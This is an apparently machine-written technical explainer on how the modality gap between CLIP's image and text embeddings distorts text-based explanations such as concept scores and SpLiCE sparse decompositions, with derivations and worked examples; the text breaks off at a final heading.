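# How the modality gap distorts text-based explanations of image embeddings

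## Image embeddings, text embeddings and the gap between them

The modality gap is the separation between the regions that image embeddings and text embeddings occupy in a shared vector space. It occurs in CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, and in related models. Researchers who study what these models represent often explain an image embedding by comparing it with the embeddings of words. Each comparison is between embeddings on opposite sides of the gap, which can change which words an explanation names and how much weight each word gets.

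### Embeddings and their similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, for instance 512 numbers for one photograph. The numbers are the coordinates of a point, which we can also treat as an arrow from the origin. To compare two embeddings, we multiply them entry by entry and add up the products to get their dot product, which depends on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions.

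CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1. The dot product and the cosine are then the same number, all embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, and distance carries the same information as the cosine: for an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $y$,

$$\|x-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x\cdot y.$$

### How CLIP learns and classifies

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, each ending in a linear map into a shared embedding space. The team first tried training a model to predict the exact words of a caption, but it learned slowly. Training a model to predict which caption belongs to which image was about four times as efficient as training it to predict the caption's words as an unordered set.

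Training of this kind is contrastive. In each step CLIP processes a batch of $N$ = 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every text. For image $i$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)},$$

and a mirror-image term does the same for each text against all the images. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. CLIP adjusts it during training and ends at 1/100, so that a difference of 0.1 between two cosines becomes a difference of 10 in the exponent.

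A trained CLIP model can classify images without labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", embeds the sentences, and picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder supplies the weights of a linear classifier. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

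A text direction is the embedding of a word or phrase used to represent a concept. A concept score is the dot product or cosine of a text direction with an image embedding. A concept has no single text direction, because the embedding changes with the wording. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a" before the class name, and by a further 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the template can lower accuracy by over 6%. Single words can also be ambiguous. "Boxer" may mean a breed of dog or an athlete, and the text encoder has no context to show which is meant.

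### Why training can leave two separate clouds

The loss depends only on the differences between cosines, not on their absolute level. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with each of the other 32,767 captions. At a temperature of 1/100, the difference becomes 15 in the exponent, so each wrong caption has about three ten-millionths of the weight of the right one, and the right one gets about 99% of the probability. Cosines of 1.00 and 0.85 would give the same result. A photograph can therefore be far from its caption without increasing the loss, provided every other caption is farther away.

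Chowers and colleagues show this with three pairs of points in a plane. The loss and its gradient, which determines how training moves the points, both come close to zero as soon as each point's true partner is its nearest neighbour in the other group, even if the two groups are well apart. Perfect overlap is still the exact minimum, but by then the gradient barely moves the points towards it. In simulations that began with two tight, separate clusters, training ended with a loss near zero and a constant offset between the clusters, perpendicular to the variation within each. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) describes the same pattern in CLIP, where matched pairs align locally while the two modalities stay globally apart.

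### The two means and the gap vector

Take a reference set of $n$ images and $m$ texts. The image mean and the text mean are their average embeddings, and the gap vector runs from the text mean to the image mean:

$$\mu_I=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i,\qquad \mu_T=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_j,\qquad g=\mu_I-\mu_T.$$

The length of $g$ is the usual measure of the gap. It depends on both the model and the reference set, since different images or captions would have different means. Centering subtracts the mean of each modality from its embeddings, which removes the difference between the means.

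Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned pictures, and projected the embeddings onto a plane. The images and captions fell into two completely separate regions. The same happened with models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences, and with untrained networks that had random weights. The gap vector for CLIP had a length of 0.82.

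A gap of 0.82 is large on a sphere of radius 1. The same paper also reports that embeddings within one modality lie in a narrow cone, with an average cosine of 0.47 between pairs of images and 0.51 between pairs of texts in CLIP's two transformers. The squared length of a modality's mean embedding is nearly equal to the average cosine within that modality, so if these averages hold for the embeddings behind the 0.82, the average cosine between an image and a text is about 0.15. Two unrelated photographs would then typically have a much higher cosine than a photograph and a sentence.

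Liang and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on COCO. The first started with random weights, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. When they moved the trained CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss rose. This is consistent with the loss being lowest at perfect overlap, because they shifted each set of embeddings as a whole and so kept any mismatches left by training. In a small simulation, the loss no longer rose once they removed the mismatched pairs.

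Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the combination of random starting weights and training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) attributes it to the loss at low temperatures, because the gap appeared even between two encoders that started with identical weights and both processed images of digits.

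The size of the gap varies a good deal from model to model. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, measured it on the COCO validation images and captions:

| Model | Image encoder | How training differs from CLIP's | Length of gap vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-B/32 | – | 0.82 |
| CLIP | ViT-L/14 | – | 0.82 |
| OpenCLIP | ViT-B/32 | other training data | 0.82 |
| OpenCLIP | ViT-L/14 | other training data | 0.80 |
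| SigLIP | ViT-B/16 | judges each image–text pair separately | 1.05 |
| SLIP | ViT-B/16 | also matches two altered copies of one image | 0.57 |
| SLIP | ViT-L/16 | also matches two altered copies of one image | 0.49 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | ViT-B/32 | temperature 0.01 | 0.88 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | ViT-B/32 | temperature 1 | 0.007 |

Only the last two rows form a controlled comparison, because those two models differ only in temperature. A high temperature nearly closes the gap but makes the model worse at finding similar images. On five collections that test this task, the high-temperature model reached an average precision of 27.0%, compared with 39.3% for the other model.

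*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, but rises slightly when the largest image encoders are paired with the largest text encoders. Zero-shot accuracy did not follow the same pattern. A short gap vector is weak evidence that the modalities agree, because it measures only the distance between their means. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) notes that this distance can be zero while the embeddings remain unaligned.

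### Four ways to explain an image with words

A photograph of a boxer dog leaping for a red frisbee on a beach has an embedding of several hundred numbers, none of which has a name. Researchers use text to name them in four main ways.

The most direct method is sparse decomposition, which writes the embedding as a weighted sum of a few text directions from a concept vocabulary, a fixed list of perhaps thousands of words. The photograph might come out as 0.3 of "dog", 0.2 of "frisbee" and 0.1 of "beach" (invented figures). Each weight then serves as the attribution to its word, meaning how much of the embedding that word accounts for.

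Researchers can also use text to describe parts of the image encoder. A Vision Transformer splits the image into patches and passes information between them through many units called attention heads, whose outputs contribute to the final embedding. To describe a head, researchers collect its contributions over many images and search for phrases whose text directions match the way those contributions vary. If the best phrases for a head are all names of colours, they interpret its contribution here as information about the red of the frisbee or the yellow of the sand.

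A concept bottleneck model uses concepts described in words to make its predictions. To recognise dog breeds, it would first compute scores for phrases such as "short muzzle", "fawn coat" and "drooping ears", and then predict the breed from those scores alone. The explanation for the answer "boxer" is the list of scores, each with its weight in the classifier.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from the image embeddings and represents each embedding as a combination of a few of them. One such direction, or atom, might be active for this photograph and for others with a flying disc. Researchers label the atoms only after training. They compare each atom with the text direction of every entry in a vocabulary and name it after the entry with the highest cosine similarity, ideally "frisbee" in this case.

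### The assumption behind all four

These methods all assume that the text embedding of a word points in the same direction, or nearly the same, as that concept does among image embeddings. The concept's direction among images can be defined without any text. For "frisbee", it is the average embedding of many photographs with a frisbee minus the average embedding of many similar photographs without one. This difference shows how an image embedding changes when a frisbee is added to the picture.

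Zero-shot classification gives some support, since text directions sort images well. But a classifier only needs the right class to score above the others, and anything all the class sentences share adds the same amount to every score, so it does not change their ranking. The shared part can still distort an explanation that reports weights or compares an atom with a word.

Radford and colleagues compared the classifier that CLIP's text encoder supplies with a linear classifier fitted to labelled images, using the same image embeddings for both. The text-based classifier did worse by 10% to 25% on most of the 27 datasets, and came within about three percentage points on only five. So directions learned from images usually separate the classes better than directions taken from words. The comparison was made for another purpose, and it doesn't measure how much of the shortfall may be due to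 badly chosen class names.

One reason to expect such differences is that the training loss never compares an image with another image or a text with another text. Two phrases that each have a cosine of 0.30 with a photograph may coincide or lie as much as 145 degrees apart, and the photograph's own term in the loss is the same either way. Mistretta and colleagues tested the effect on images using 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats. They discarded photographs until the prompts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" ranked all the remaining ones without error. Then they used the dog photographs as queries in place of the prompts. On average, cats took 26.8% of the places that dogs would have filled in a perfect ranking, so many dogs lay closer to some cats than to some other dogs. A text direction can thus pick out the right images and still be a poor guide to how those images are arranged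 relative to one another.

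## How the gap enters the score between an image and a concept

A concept score is a single number, but it mixes what is particular to one photograph and one word with what all photographs, or all texts, have in common. To separate these, write each embedding as the mean of its modality plus a remainder: $x=\mu_I+x'$ for the image and $t=\mu_T+t'$ for the text direction. Multiplying out gives four terms:

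$$x\cdot t=\mu_I\cdot\mu_T+\mu_I\cdot t'+x'\cdot\mu_T+x'\cdot t'.$$

Only $x'\cdot t'$ compares what is distinctive about this image with what is distinctive about this concept. It is also all that remains after centering, if we do not rescale the vectors afterwards. Whether the other terms affect an explanation depends on what it ranks:

| Term | Ranking concepts for one image | Ranking images for one concept |
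|---|---|---|
| $\mu_I\cdot\mu_T$ | constant | constant |
| $\mu_I\cdot t'$ | varies | constant |
| $x'\cdot\mu_T$ | constant | varies |
| $x'\cdot t'$ | varies | varies |

A method that lists the best words for a photograph ranks concepts for one image. The ranking depends on $x'\cdot t'$ and $\mu_I\cdot t'$. The second term, which we can call the concept bias, raises or lowers a word's score by the same amount in every photograph. A search for the photographs that best fit "frisbee" ranks images for one concept, and there $x'\cdot\mu_T$ gives some photographs higher scores than others regardless of the word.

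The constant term drops out of both rankings, but it makes up a large part of the score. In CLIP it is about 0.15, the average cosine between an image and a text, as estimated above. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a COCO photograph and its own caption are on average 1.18 apart, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30. The constant term is therefore about half of the score between a photograph and its caption.

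### A worked example

In a simplified example using the photograph of the boxer dog on the beach, embeddings have only three coordinates and need not have length 1. The image mean is $(0.5, 0, 0)$ and the text mean is $(-0.5, 0, 0)$. The remainders are $(0, 0.3, 0.1)$ for the photograph, $(-0.1, 0.5, 0)$ for "dog" and $(0.15, 0, 0.5)$ for "beach".

| Term | "dog" | "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_I\cdot\mu_T$ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
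| $\mu_I\cdot t'$ | −0.05 | 0.075 |
| $x'\cdot\mu_T$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x'\cdot t'$ (the centered score) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Raw score | −0.15 | −0.125 |

The centered score for "dog" is three times that for "beach", yet "beach" has the higher raw score because its concept bias is 0.125 higher. That is more than the 0.10 by which "dog" leads in the centered scores. The difference in bias would be the same for any other photograph, including one taken indoors.

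The order of images can change in the same way. Suppose a second photograph has the remainder $(-0.2, 0.2, 0)$. Its centered score for "dog" is 0.12, below the first photograph's 0.15. But $x'\cdot\mu_T$ adds 0.1 to its raw score, bringing it to −0.08, so a search for "dog" with raw scores would rank the second photograph first.

### How much of the bias comes from the gap

The concept bias involves the image mean, and the image mean is the text mean plus the gap vector. For two concepts $a$ and $b$, the difference in bias therefore has two parts:

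$$\mu_I\cdot(t_a-t_b)=g\cdot(t_a-t_b)+\mu_T\cdot(t_a-t_b).$$

The part with $g$ is due to the gap. The part with $\mu_T$ would remain even if the images and texts had the same mean. In the example, $g$ is $(1, 0, 0)$ and "dog" minus "beach" is $(-0.25, 0.5, -0.5)$. The gap lowers the score of "dog" relative to "beach" by 0.25, and the text mean raises it by 0.125. If we closed the gap by moving the image mean onto the text mean, "dog" would lead by 0.225, of which 0.10 comes from the centered scores.

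In CLIP the text-mean part has a simple meaning, because every text embedding has length 1. Expanding $\|t-\mu_T\|^2$ gives

$$\mu_T\cdot(t_a-t_b)=\tfrac12\left(\|t'_b\|^2-\|t'_a\|^2\right),$$

so this part favours whichever concept lies closer to the text mean. That may look like a plain distortion in favour of ordinary phrases, but it also corrects for something. On its own, $x'\cdot t'$ tends to give more extreme scores to concepts with long remainders. Adding $\mu_T\cdot t'$ turns it into

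$$x'\cdot t'+\mu_T\cdot t'=-\tfrac12\|x'-t'\|^2+\text{terms that are the same for every concept}.$$

Without the gap, the raw score would therefore rank concepts by how close their remainders are to the image's remainder, which is sensible. Removing the whole concept bias removes this correction as well as the effect of the gap.

### When the gap is harmless

Suppose we close the gap by subtracting $g$ from every image embedding. The score of concept $t$ changes from $x\cdot t$ to $x\cdot t-g\cdot t$. The order of the concepts stays the same for every possible image exactly when $g\cdot t$ has the same value for all of them, that is, when

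$$g\cdot(t_a-t_b)=0\quad\text{for every pair of concepts in the vocabulary}.$$

The gap vector $g$ must be orthogonal (at right angles) to the differences between texts. For ranking images by one concept, $g$ must instead be orthogonal to the differences between images, and either condition can hold without the other.

The effect of the gap vector $g$ on the ranking of concepts depends on its angle to the differences between their text embeddings, as well as its length. A long $g$ at right angles to all these differences does not change any ranking, but a much shorter one at another angle may. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) makes the related point that, in zero-shot classification, bringing the two means closer can still change the order of the class scores and lower accuracy.

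Subtracting a fixed vector $c$ from all the texts can't reorder an image's concepts, because it changes every score for that image by the same amount, $x\cdot c$. A shift can reorder them only if we shift the image, or rescale the texts after shifting them. The text mean cancels in a difference such as $t_a-t_b$, including when researchers edit an image embedding by adding the difference between two texts.

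### Why training might produce a right angle

Chowers and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect orthogonality, which explains the perpendicular offset between the two clusters in their simulations. For each image, the training loss uses probabilities over the texts that sum to 1. A text nearer to the images than other texts gets a higher probability than average, so the gradient pushes it away, while a text farther from the images gets a lower one and is pulled closer. Early training therefore flattens each cluster along the gap.

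Once the clusters are completely flat in some direction and the probabilities for each text sum to exactly 1, the forces along that direction cancel. Training then aligns the pairs only in the other directions, which leaves the gap vector orthogonal to the differences within each modality, as the ranking of concepts requires. Chowers and colleagues checked the balance of probabilities in a small simulation, where it held approximately late in training but not at the start.

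*Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy, 2024) derives the same geometry differently. It shows that, under a similar balance assumption, the gradient on an image embedding is a weighted sum of differences between text embeddings, so training cannot move an image embedding along a direction in which all text embeddings have the same value. Many such directions seem to exist before training. In a CLIP model with random weights, 25 dimensions held 99% of the variance of COCO images and 230 held 99% of the variance of the captions, so at least 257 of the 512 dimensions were nearly constant, with different constants for images and texts.

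Chowers and colleagues dispute that this loss of dimensions causes the gap, because a gap also persisted in simulations that started with equal variance in every direction. For concept scores, this dispute matters less than the fact that both accounts derive an exact right angle from idealised conditions, which a trained model may satisfy only approximately.

### How close CLIP comes

Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy summarise the geometry as $x-y=c+\epsilon$ for an image $x$ and its caption $y$. Here $c$ is a constant gap vector orthogonal to the differences within each modality, and $\epsilon$ is random noise that varies from pair to pair. To test this on CLIP, they divided COCO's image-caption pairs into random groups of 100 and took the average difference within each group as that group's gap:

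| Property | What they computed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap length | length of a group's gap | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gap direction | cosine between the gaps of two groups | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonality | cosine between a group's gap and the difference between two of its images | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Noise mean | average noise in each coordinate | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noise direction | cosine between the noise of two pairs in a group | 0.00 | 0.10 |

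Zhang and colleagues had earlier measured the cosine between the average gap and each image's remainder. For CLIP, the mean cosine was 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.06 on both COCO and ImageNet. For models of medical images, video and amino-acid sequences, the means were at most 0.03 and the standard deviations were between 0.06 and 0.13.

The near-zero means are weak evidence of orthogonality because they would be near zero in almost any case. Remainders average to zero by definition, so their dot products with the gap vector do too. For differences between two images, swapping the images flips the sign of the cosine, so the cosines average to about zero when the order is arbitrary. The standard deviation of the cosines is more informative. It would be about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044, for a random direction in 512 dimensions. For CLIP's gap vector it is 0.06, so the vector is nearly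 perpendicular to most image differences, but slightly less so than a random direction would be.

Both papers also computed orthogonality from images, but the ranking of concepts depends on texts. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy infer the result for texts from the constancy of the gap. If every image differs from its caption by the same vector, then two captions differ from each other exactly as their images do. In practice, the difference varies considerably from pair to pair. An image and its caption are 1.18 apart on average, and the constant part of the difference has a length of 0.83, which leaves noise with a length of about 0.84, roughly as long as the gap itself. The cosine of 0.99 between groups is consistent with this, because averaging 100 pairs makes the noise ten times shorter.

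The gap also varies between classes. Zhang and colleagues computed a separate gap for each class and compared its direction with that of the average gap. The mean cosine was 0.94 on COCO and 0.83 on ImageNet, or angles of about 20 and 34 degrees. One constant vector therefore describes the average gap well, but describes the gap between a particular class's photographs and its texts less accurately.

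### Classifiers that cross the gap

An orthogonal gap can have no effect on some classifiers. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier trained on image embeddings with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights. If all images have the same coordinate along $g$, that coordinate can't help distinguish the classes, and under the paper's conditions the penalty drives its weight to zero. The classifier then gives the same output for a caption as for its image.

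This result protects concept scores less. When the weights are text directions, they come from the text encoder, so no penalty in the classifier removes their components along $g$.

In practice, the gap did affect the trained classifiers. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise 80 kinds of object in COCO images, then tested it on captions. Its macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each kind of object and averages over the 80, was 67.9% on images and 54.3% on captions. Centering both modalities raised the score on captions to 61.7% and barely changed the score on images. Under the exact conditions of the proof, centering would have made no difference.

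The reverse experiment, which trained a linear classifier on captions and tested it on images, is more like text-based explanations, which also apply directions from text to images. Centering lowered the classifier's macro F1 slightly, from 48.3% to 47.7%, but raised its micro F1 from 53.2% to 57.8%. Micro F1 pools all decisions, which gives common objects more weight, so centering seems to have helped mainly with those.

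Zhang and colleagues also used text to find the weaknesses of image classifiers. They trained one classifier to separate waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land. Written descriptions of waterbirds on land gave a predicted accuracy of 32.6%, close to the 32.3% measured on real photographs. A test on synthetic shapes also used CLIP, but the match was much worse. Descriptions of pink triangles gave a predicted accuracy of 50.4%, while the accuracy on the images was 98.6%.

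Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy trained a captioning model on text embeddings alone and then gave it image embeddings. Its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, was 13.0. Centering the embeddings, which removes the constant gap between the image and text means, raised the score to 25.2. Adding random noise to the text embeddings during training raised it to 87.6 without centering and 93.3 with it. For this task, making the model robust to variation between pairs helped far more than removing the constant gap.

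### Why a small angle can matter

How large is the gap part when the angle is nearly right? CLIP's gap vector has a length of 0.82. Two typical texts have a cosine of about 0.51, so they are about 0.99 apart. If the cosine between the gap vector and their difference is 0.06, an angle of nearly 87 degrees, then

$$g\cdot(t_a-t_b)\approx0.82\times0.99\times0.06\approx0.05.$$

The figure of 0.06 was measured on images and may differ for words, but it gives a rough scale. A photograph has a cosine of about 0.30 with its own caption and about 0.15 with an unrelated one, so a gap part of 0.05 is a third of that difference. The cosines of two words that both suit the photograph may differ by much less. If "dog" leads "beach" by 0.02 without the gap part, a gap part of 0.05 in favour of "beach" reverses the order. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, the same 0.05 multiplies the odds of "beach" against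 "dog" by about 150.

The scale explains how the gap vector can be almost orthogonal to the variation within a modality and still change which of two closely scored candidates ranks higher. The vector is long and shifts a candidate's score the same way for every image, while the distinctive parts of an image and its caption match only loosely. The same averages imply a cosine of roughly 0.3 between $x'$ and the remainder of the true caption.

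Experiments that change the gap are consistent with this. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings along the gap vector and rescaled them to length 1. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 56.5% with a smaller gap on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, and from 90.1% to 90.8% with a larger gap on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. No prediction would have changed if the gap vector were exactly orthogonal to the differences within both modalities. These accuracies are the best over a range of gap sizes, so they probably overstate what a user would gain by choosing a size in advance.

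The same intervention changed which labels CLIP assigned to faces. Liang and colleagues classified 10,954 portraits using a list of labels that included "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". When they widened the gap from 0.82 to 0.97, the share of white faces that received one of these three labels fell from 15.5% to 13.2%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Measuring the bias along one direction

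Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured the bias more directly. They pooled image and text embeddings and found the direction in which the combined set varies most. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using CLIP and SigLIP, this direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean. The vector between the means therefore nearly coincides with the direction of greatest variation. The coordinate along that direction also separated images from texts perfectly.

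Call this direction $v$. Sharma and Saxena apply the four-term expansion to the coordinates along $v$ and keep everything else in one further term. Let $\bar\beta_I$ and $\bar\beta_T$ be the average coordinates of images and texts, and let $r_x$ and $r_t$ be the deviations of one image and one text from those averages. Then

$$x\cdot t=S_\perp+\bar\beta_I\bar\beta_T+\bar\beta_I r_t+\bar\beta_T r_x+r_x r_t,$$

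where $S_\perp$ is the dot product of the parts of $x$ and $t$ orthogonal to $v$. For one image, $\bar\beta_I r_t$ is the concept bias along $v$.

They tested its effect by subtracting $\bar\beta_I v$ from every image embedding, the simplest of the four gap-removal operations they compared. This lowers the score of class $c$ by $\bar\beta_I$ times the coordinate of its text embedding along $v$. The amount is the same for every image but depends on the class. If all the text embeddings had the same coordinate along $v$, no prediction would change.

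The test covered three encoders on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, EuroSAT and the house numbers of SVHN. On average, the subtraction changed 27.07% of predictions, and accuracy fell from 60.71% to 58.65%. Of all predictions, 7.82% went from right to wrong and 5.76% from wrong to right, so about 13.5% went from one wrong class to another. Those last changes do not affect accuracy, but an explanation would name a different word in each case.

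To find which terms were responsible, Sharma and Saxena rebuilt the scores from parts of the decomposition. Using only $S_\perp$ and the concept bias along $v$, they recovered 93.84% of the prediction changes, and adding $r_x r_t$ raised the share above 99.99%. The changes therefore come almost entirely from the bias, and the way an individual image and text vary together along $v$ contributes only a little.

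The 27% reflects more than the gap part. Subtracting $\bar\beta_I v$ moves the average image to zero along $v$, whereas closing the gap would move it to the average text. The subtraction therefore also removes the text-mean part along $v$, and with it some of the correction for long remainders. This may explain part of the lost accuracy, but Sharma and Saxena did not test the two parts separately. Their result does show that the texts' coordinates along $v$ differ enough to change more than a quarter of the predictions, even though both earlier papers found near-right angles among images.

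## Sparse decomposition of an image embedding into words

A concept score rates every word separately, so "dog", "puppy" and "boxer" may all score highly because of the same dog. A sparse decomposition divides the image embedding among the words, so once "dog" accounts for part of it, "puppy" gets weight only for what remains. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind for CLIP that needs neither training nor labelled images.

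### The steps of SpLiCE

The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. After filtering out unsafe content, Bhalla and colleagues kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. They then removed near-duplicates so that no two entries have a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped any phrase whose cosine similarity with the average of its two words was above 0.9.

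SpLiCE then centers both modalities. Here the image mean $\mu_I$ is the average over COCO's training images, the text mean $\mu_T$ is the average over the vocabulary, and $\sigma$ stands for rescaling to length 1:

$$z=\sigma(x-\mu_I),\qquad c_j=\sigma(t_j-\mu_T).$$

The next step looks for weights $w_j$, none of them negative, that bring the weighted sum of the words close to the image. With the vectors $c_j$ as the columns of a matrix $C$, SpLiCE minimises

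$$\|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j .$$

Statisticians call this a Lasso problem. The first term measures the error and the second charges for every bit of weight, which leaves most weights at exactly zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule for which words survive:

$$c_j\cdot(z-Cw)=\lambda\ \text{ if } w_j>0,\qquad c_j\cdot(z-Cw)\le\lambda\ \text{ if } w_j=0.$$

The vector $z-Cw$ is the part of the image embedding that the chosen words leave unexplained. A word enters the explanation only if its dot product with what the other words leave unexplained exceeds $\lambda$. If only one word enters, its weight is its cosine with the image minus $\lambda$. Bhalla and colleagues set $\lambda$ to about 0.2 or 0.3 for most datasets, which left 5 to 20 words. At $\lambda=0.2$, a word with a cosine of 0.35 would get a weight of 0.15 on its own, and a word with a cosine of 0.25 would get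 0.05, so a cosine 1.4 times as large gives a weight three times as large.

To turn the words back into an embedding, SpLiCE adds the image mean and rescales:

$$\hat x=\sigma(Cw+\mu_I).$$

### The condition that the gap violates

Bhalla and colleagues give conditions under which an image embedding is exactly a sparse sum of text directions. They state four, and their proof uses a fifth:

1. Each image or text involves only a few concepts.
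2. The embedding depends on these concepts alone, and not on such things as camera angle, lighting or sentence structure.
3. The embedding is linear in the concepts, so that their contributions add up.
4. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.
5. Each concept on its own corresponds to a word or short phrase.

The conditions are sufficient for a sparse decomposition into words, but Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that they hold exactly. The second and third conditions make an image embedding a sum $\sum_i\omega_i a_i$, where $\omega_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ and $a_i$ is the embedding of an image that shows only that concept. The first makes most of the amounts zero. The fourth lets us replace each image direction $a_i$ with the text direction $t_i$, and the fifth makes $t_i$ the embedding of a vocabulary entry.

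The modality gap violates the fourth condition. Without that condition, the image is still a sparse sum of image directions, but the same weights may not work for text directions. Centering fully fixes this only if $a_i$ and $t_i$ differ by the same vector for every concept. As the previous section showed, the difference between an image and its caption in CLIP has a varying part about as long as the constant part, so centering is only a partial fix.

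Bhalla and colleagues consider linearity the most critical condition. To test it, they placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter, then fitted the embedding of the whole canvas as a weighted sum of the two images' separate embeddings. On three image datasets, the average weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, and the cosine similarity between the fitted and true embeddings was 0.75 or 0.76. For pairs of captions joined end to end, it was 0.88.

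The shared image mean accounts for part of this agreement. If any two images have a cosine of 0.47, the average that Liang and colleagues found in CLIP, then a sum of two unrelated photographs' embeddings, each weighted by 0.32, has a cosine of 0.55 with the embedding of a third. The canvases fit better than this, so the test supports linearity, but less strongly than their cosine of 0.76 alone suggests.

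### Why nonnegative weights make the gap worse

SpLiCE rules out negative weights because most concepts have no natural opposite, so a negative weight on "tiger", for example, would be hard to interpret. Even when a concept has an opposite, CLIP does not place it in the opposite direction. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centering and 0.14 after. For a word and the same word preceded by "not", the averages were 0.87 and 0.61.

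Requiring nonnegative weights restricts which vectors a dictionary can represent. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes the representable vectors as a cone, the set of all sums of the dictionary's directions with nonnegative weights. A vector outside the cone has no exact decomposition, even if the dictionary is large, and the modality gap can put image embeddings outside the cone of the text embeddings.

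Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let the first coordinate stand for modality and the second for content. The text direction for "dog" is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and the one for "car" is $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. We set the penalty to zero and decompose two photographs of dogs:

| Photograph | Dot product with "dog" | Dot product with "car" | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "car" | Cosine of reconstruction |
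|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\tfrac12)$ | 0 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | none |

The first photograph has the same content coordinate as "dog", yet "dog" gets half the weight it should, and the reconstruction is 60 degrees away from the photograph's embedding. The second photograph lies farther out on the image side. Its content coordinate is still positive, but neither word has a positive dot product with it, so both weights are zero and the explanation contains no words.

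Centering restores the match between the photograph and "dog". The average of the two words is $(-\tfrac12,0)$. Suppose the image mean has the photograph's first coordinate and a second coordinate of zero, as it would if the reference set were the photograph and its mirror image across the first axis. After subtracting the means and rescaling, the photograph and "dog" are both $(0,1)$, so "dog" gets a weight of 1 and the reconstruction is exact.

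If negative weights were allowed, decomposing the raw embeddings would give a misleading result. The first photograph's embedding is exactly −1 times the embedding of "car", so the best solution gives "car" a weight of −1 and "dog" a weight of zero. This reconstructs the photograph's embedding perfectly but leaves the dog out of the explanation.

The same thing happens in the earlier three-dimensional example of the boxer on the beach. The raw scores of "dog" and "beach" were both negative, so a nonnegative decomposition of the raw embeddings would give both words a weight of zero. When the embeddings are centered but not rescaled, a nonnegative decomposition with no penalty gives "dog" a weight of 0.59 and "beach" a weight of 0.22.

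Real CLIP scores are mostly small and positive, so the effect is less drastic but still present. Each raw text direction is the text mean plus a remainder. If the weights add up to $s$, the weighted sum contains $s\,\mu_T$ whatever the words are, and the part of the squared error that involves only the means is

$$\|\mu_I-s\,\mu_T\|^2,\quad\text{smallest at}\quad s=\frac{\mu_I\cdot\mu_T}{\|\mu_T\|^2}.$$

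With the earlier averages for CLIP, this is 0.15/0.51, or about 0.3. It would be 1 if the two means coincided. The gap therefore pulls the total weight towards a much smaller value, regardless of what the photograph shows. The concept bias also affects which words enter the explanation, because the selection rule would then use the raw dot product $x\cdot t_j$, which includes $\mu_I\cdot t_j'$. A word with a high concept bias passes the threshold more easily for every photograph.

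### What centering changed in practice

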